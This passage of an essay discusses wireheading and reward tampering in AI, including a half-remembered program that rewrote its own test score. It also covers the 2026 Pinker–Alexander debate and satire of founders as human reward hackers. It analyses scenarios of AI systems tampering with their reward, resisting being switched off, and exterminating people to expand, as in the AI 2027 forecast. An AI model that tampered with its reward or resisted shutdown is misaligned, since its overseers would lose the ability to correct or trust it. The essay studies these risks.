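The evidence in the post is weaker. Alexander remembers hearing about a program that wrote other programs by trial and error, keeping the ones that scored best on a test. It eventually produced code that broke into the test and set its own score to an extremely high number. Alexander couldn't find the source. Even if the story is accurate, some piece of code happened to change the number and the selection process kept it, without any program aiming for a high score. This is reward-function tampering in the technical sense, but it isn't evidence about whether an intelligent system would set out to do the same.

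Alexander also writes, with a warning about oversimplification, that the brain does whatever tends to maximise reward. Later in the post, he undermines this simple picture by asking why a person can understand wireheading perfectly well and feel no urge to get an electrode. Turner and Byrnes later answered that reward shapes what we want without being the thing we want. This could apply to machines too, so Alexander is too quick to treat wireheading as the natural course for any sufficiently intelligent learner.

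The warning's strongest example is heroin. The drug affects rats much as it affects people, but animals never evolved a defence against it because none was clever enough to make it in pure form. Brains that had worked well for hundreds of millions of years became dangerous to their owners once people learned enough chemistry to make the drug. This supports the post's warning about AIs that fail only once they become far more capable, and it does so even if most trained systems turn out not to be reward-seekers.

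Critics of such warnings have often attacked a different scenario. *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, mocks the whole subject as an idea that "eats smart people". It describes the supposed danger as a machine with "hypergoals" that manipulates people or uses their bodies as raw material. Joscha Bach's Lebowski theorem (2018), which holds that a superintelligent AI would not bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward function, is a neat reply to that scenario. As reassurance, however, it overlooks the AI's need to keep anyone from switching it off.

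The talk opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They could calculate the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a trained AI, so we should be cautious about both the warning and the joke.

### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. Pinker declined, and the two argued in writing instead. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most AI doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, an AI that consumes our bodies to make paperclips.

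The paperclip maximiser and the wirehead are conflicting stories, though readers could easily take them for versions of the same one. The paperclip maximiser wants real paperclips, so a false count is worthless to it. A reward maximiser that is rewarded according to the count would rather falsify it. Evidence that trained models chase their reward signals therefore makes the literal paperclip story less likely and the story of an AI that guards its reward more likely. Finding one story preposterous is not a reason to dismiss the other.

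Pinker also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that grows without limit. He describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the argument for danger depends on nothing more mysterious than this.

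This dispute matters less for wireheading than for extinction. Tampering takes very little general ability, as the small models in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles showed. The paper test that Cohen imagines is the kind of experiment that Pinker says a mechanism must rely on. Pinker's objection is much stronger against the later step, in which the agent has to outwit everyone who might take its reward away, because that requires broad abilities and probably a lot of knowledge that the agent can't get by thinking alone.

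Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the extinction scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write. The AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, eventually finds that people are in its way, and kills them with biological weapons. This resembles the competition for energy in Cohen and colleagues' argument, but here the AI is expanding its own civilisation rather than protecting a reward signal.

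One detail of the forecast comes close to hyperporn for machines. The AI has confused drives left over from its training, and its final world contains human-like creatures that sit in offices and excitedly approve of what it does. Their approval is a manufactured substitute for human approval, much like the synthetic inputs that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. This odd scenario illustrates a serious possibility, though Pinker's readers may well find it absurd.

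A few days after Pinker's second piece, Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, judged the debate between Alexander and Pinker in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Robbins's Rand notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned, so they disagree only about the nature of the machine. She complains that the machine perceives nothing and can't form concepts, but grants for the sake of argument that it could have goals its builders didn't intend. Her complaint makes little difference to wireheading, because a program that rewrites its own test gets the reward whether or not it has concepts in Rand's sense.

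### Wireheading as satire

Satirists have used the idea mostly to make fun of people. In the 1920s the biologist Julian Huxley wrote a short poem in which tapeworms agree that progress means losing one's brain, on the way to a "true Nirvana" of digestion. The Lebowski theorem, named after a film character known for doing as little as possible, is a joke about the assumption that a superintelligence would be ambitious.

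In March 2026 *Harper's* published Sam Kriss's "Child's Play", a mocking portrait of young technology founders in San Francisco. The passages in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* describe a human version of reward hacking. Investors wanted to back founders with "agency", meaning people who get things done without waiting for permission. As far as Kriss could tell, being highly agentic had less to do with getting things done than with constantly seeking attention online. The passages don't use the word hyperporn or discuss machines that seize control of their own reward.

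In AI terms, the investors supply the reward. They want it to stand for achievement, but they can more easily see attention. A founder who becomes famous without building anything is like the racing boat in its lagoon. The founder doesn't have to interfere with the investors' judgement, because it was already easy to exploit.

Kriss also describes Donald Boat, an internet personality who pestered OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, into buying him a gaming computer. Other people then gave Boat things simply because Altman had, and they didn't want to miss out. This is closer to feedback tampering, because Boat's first success changed what the next donors were willing to reward. Boat told Kriss that he thinks video games are a waste of time and doesn't use the computer.
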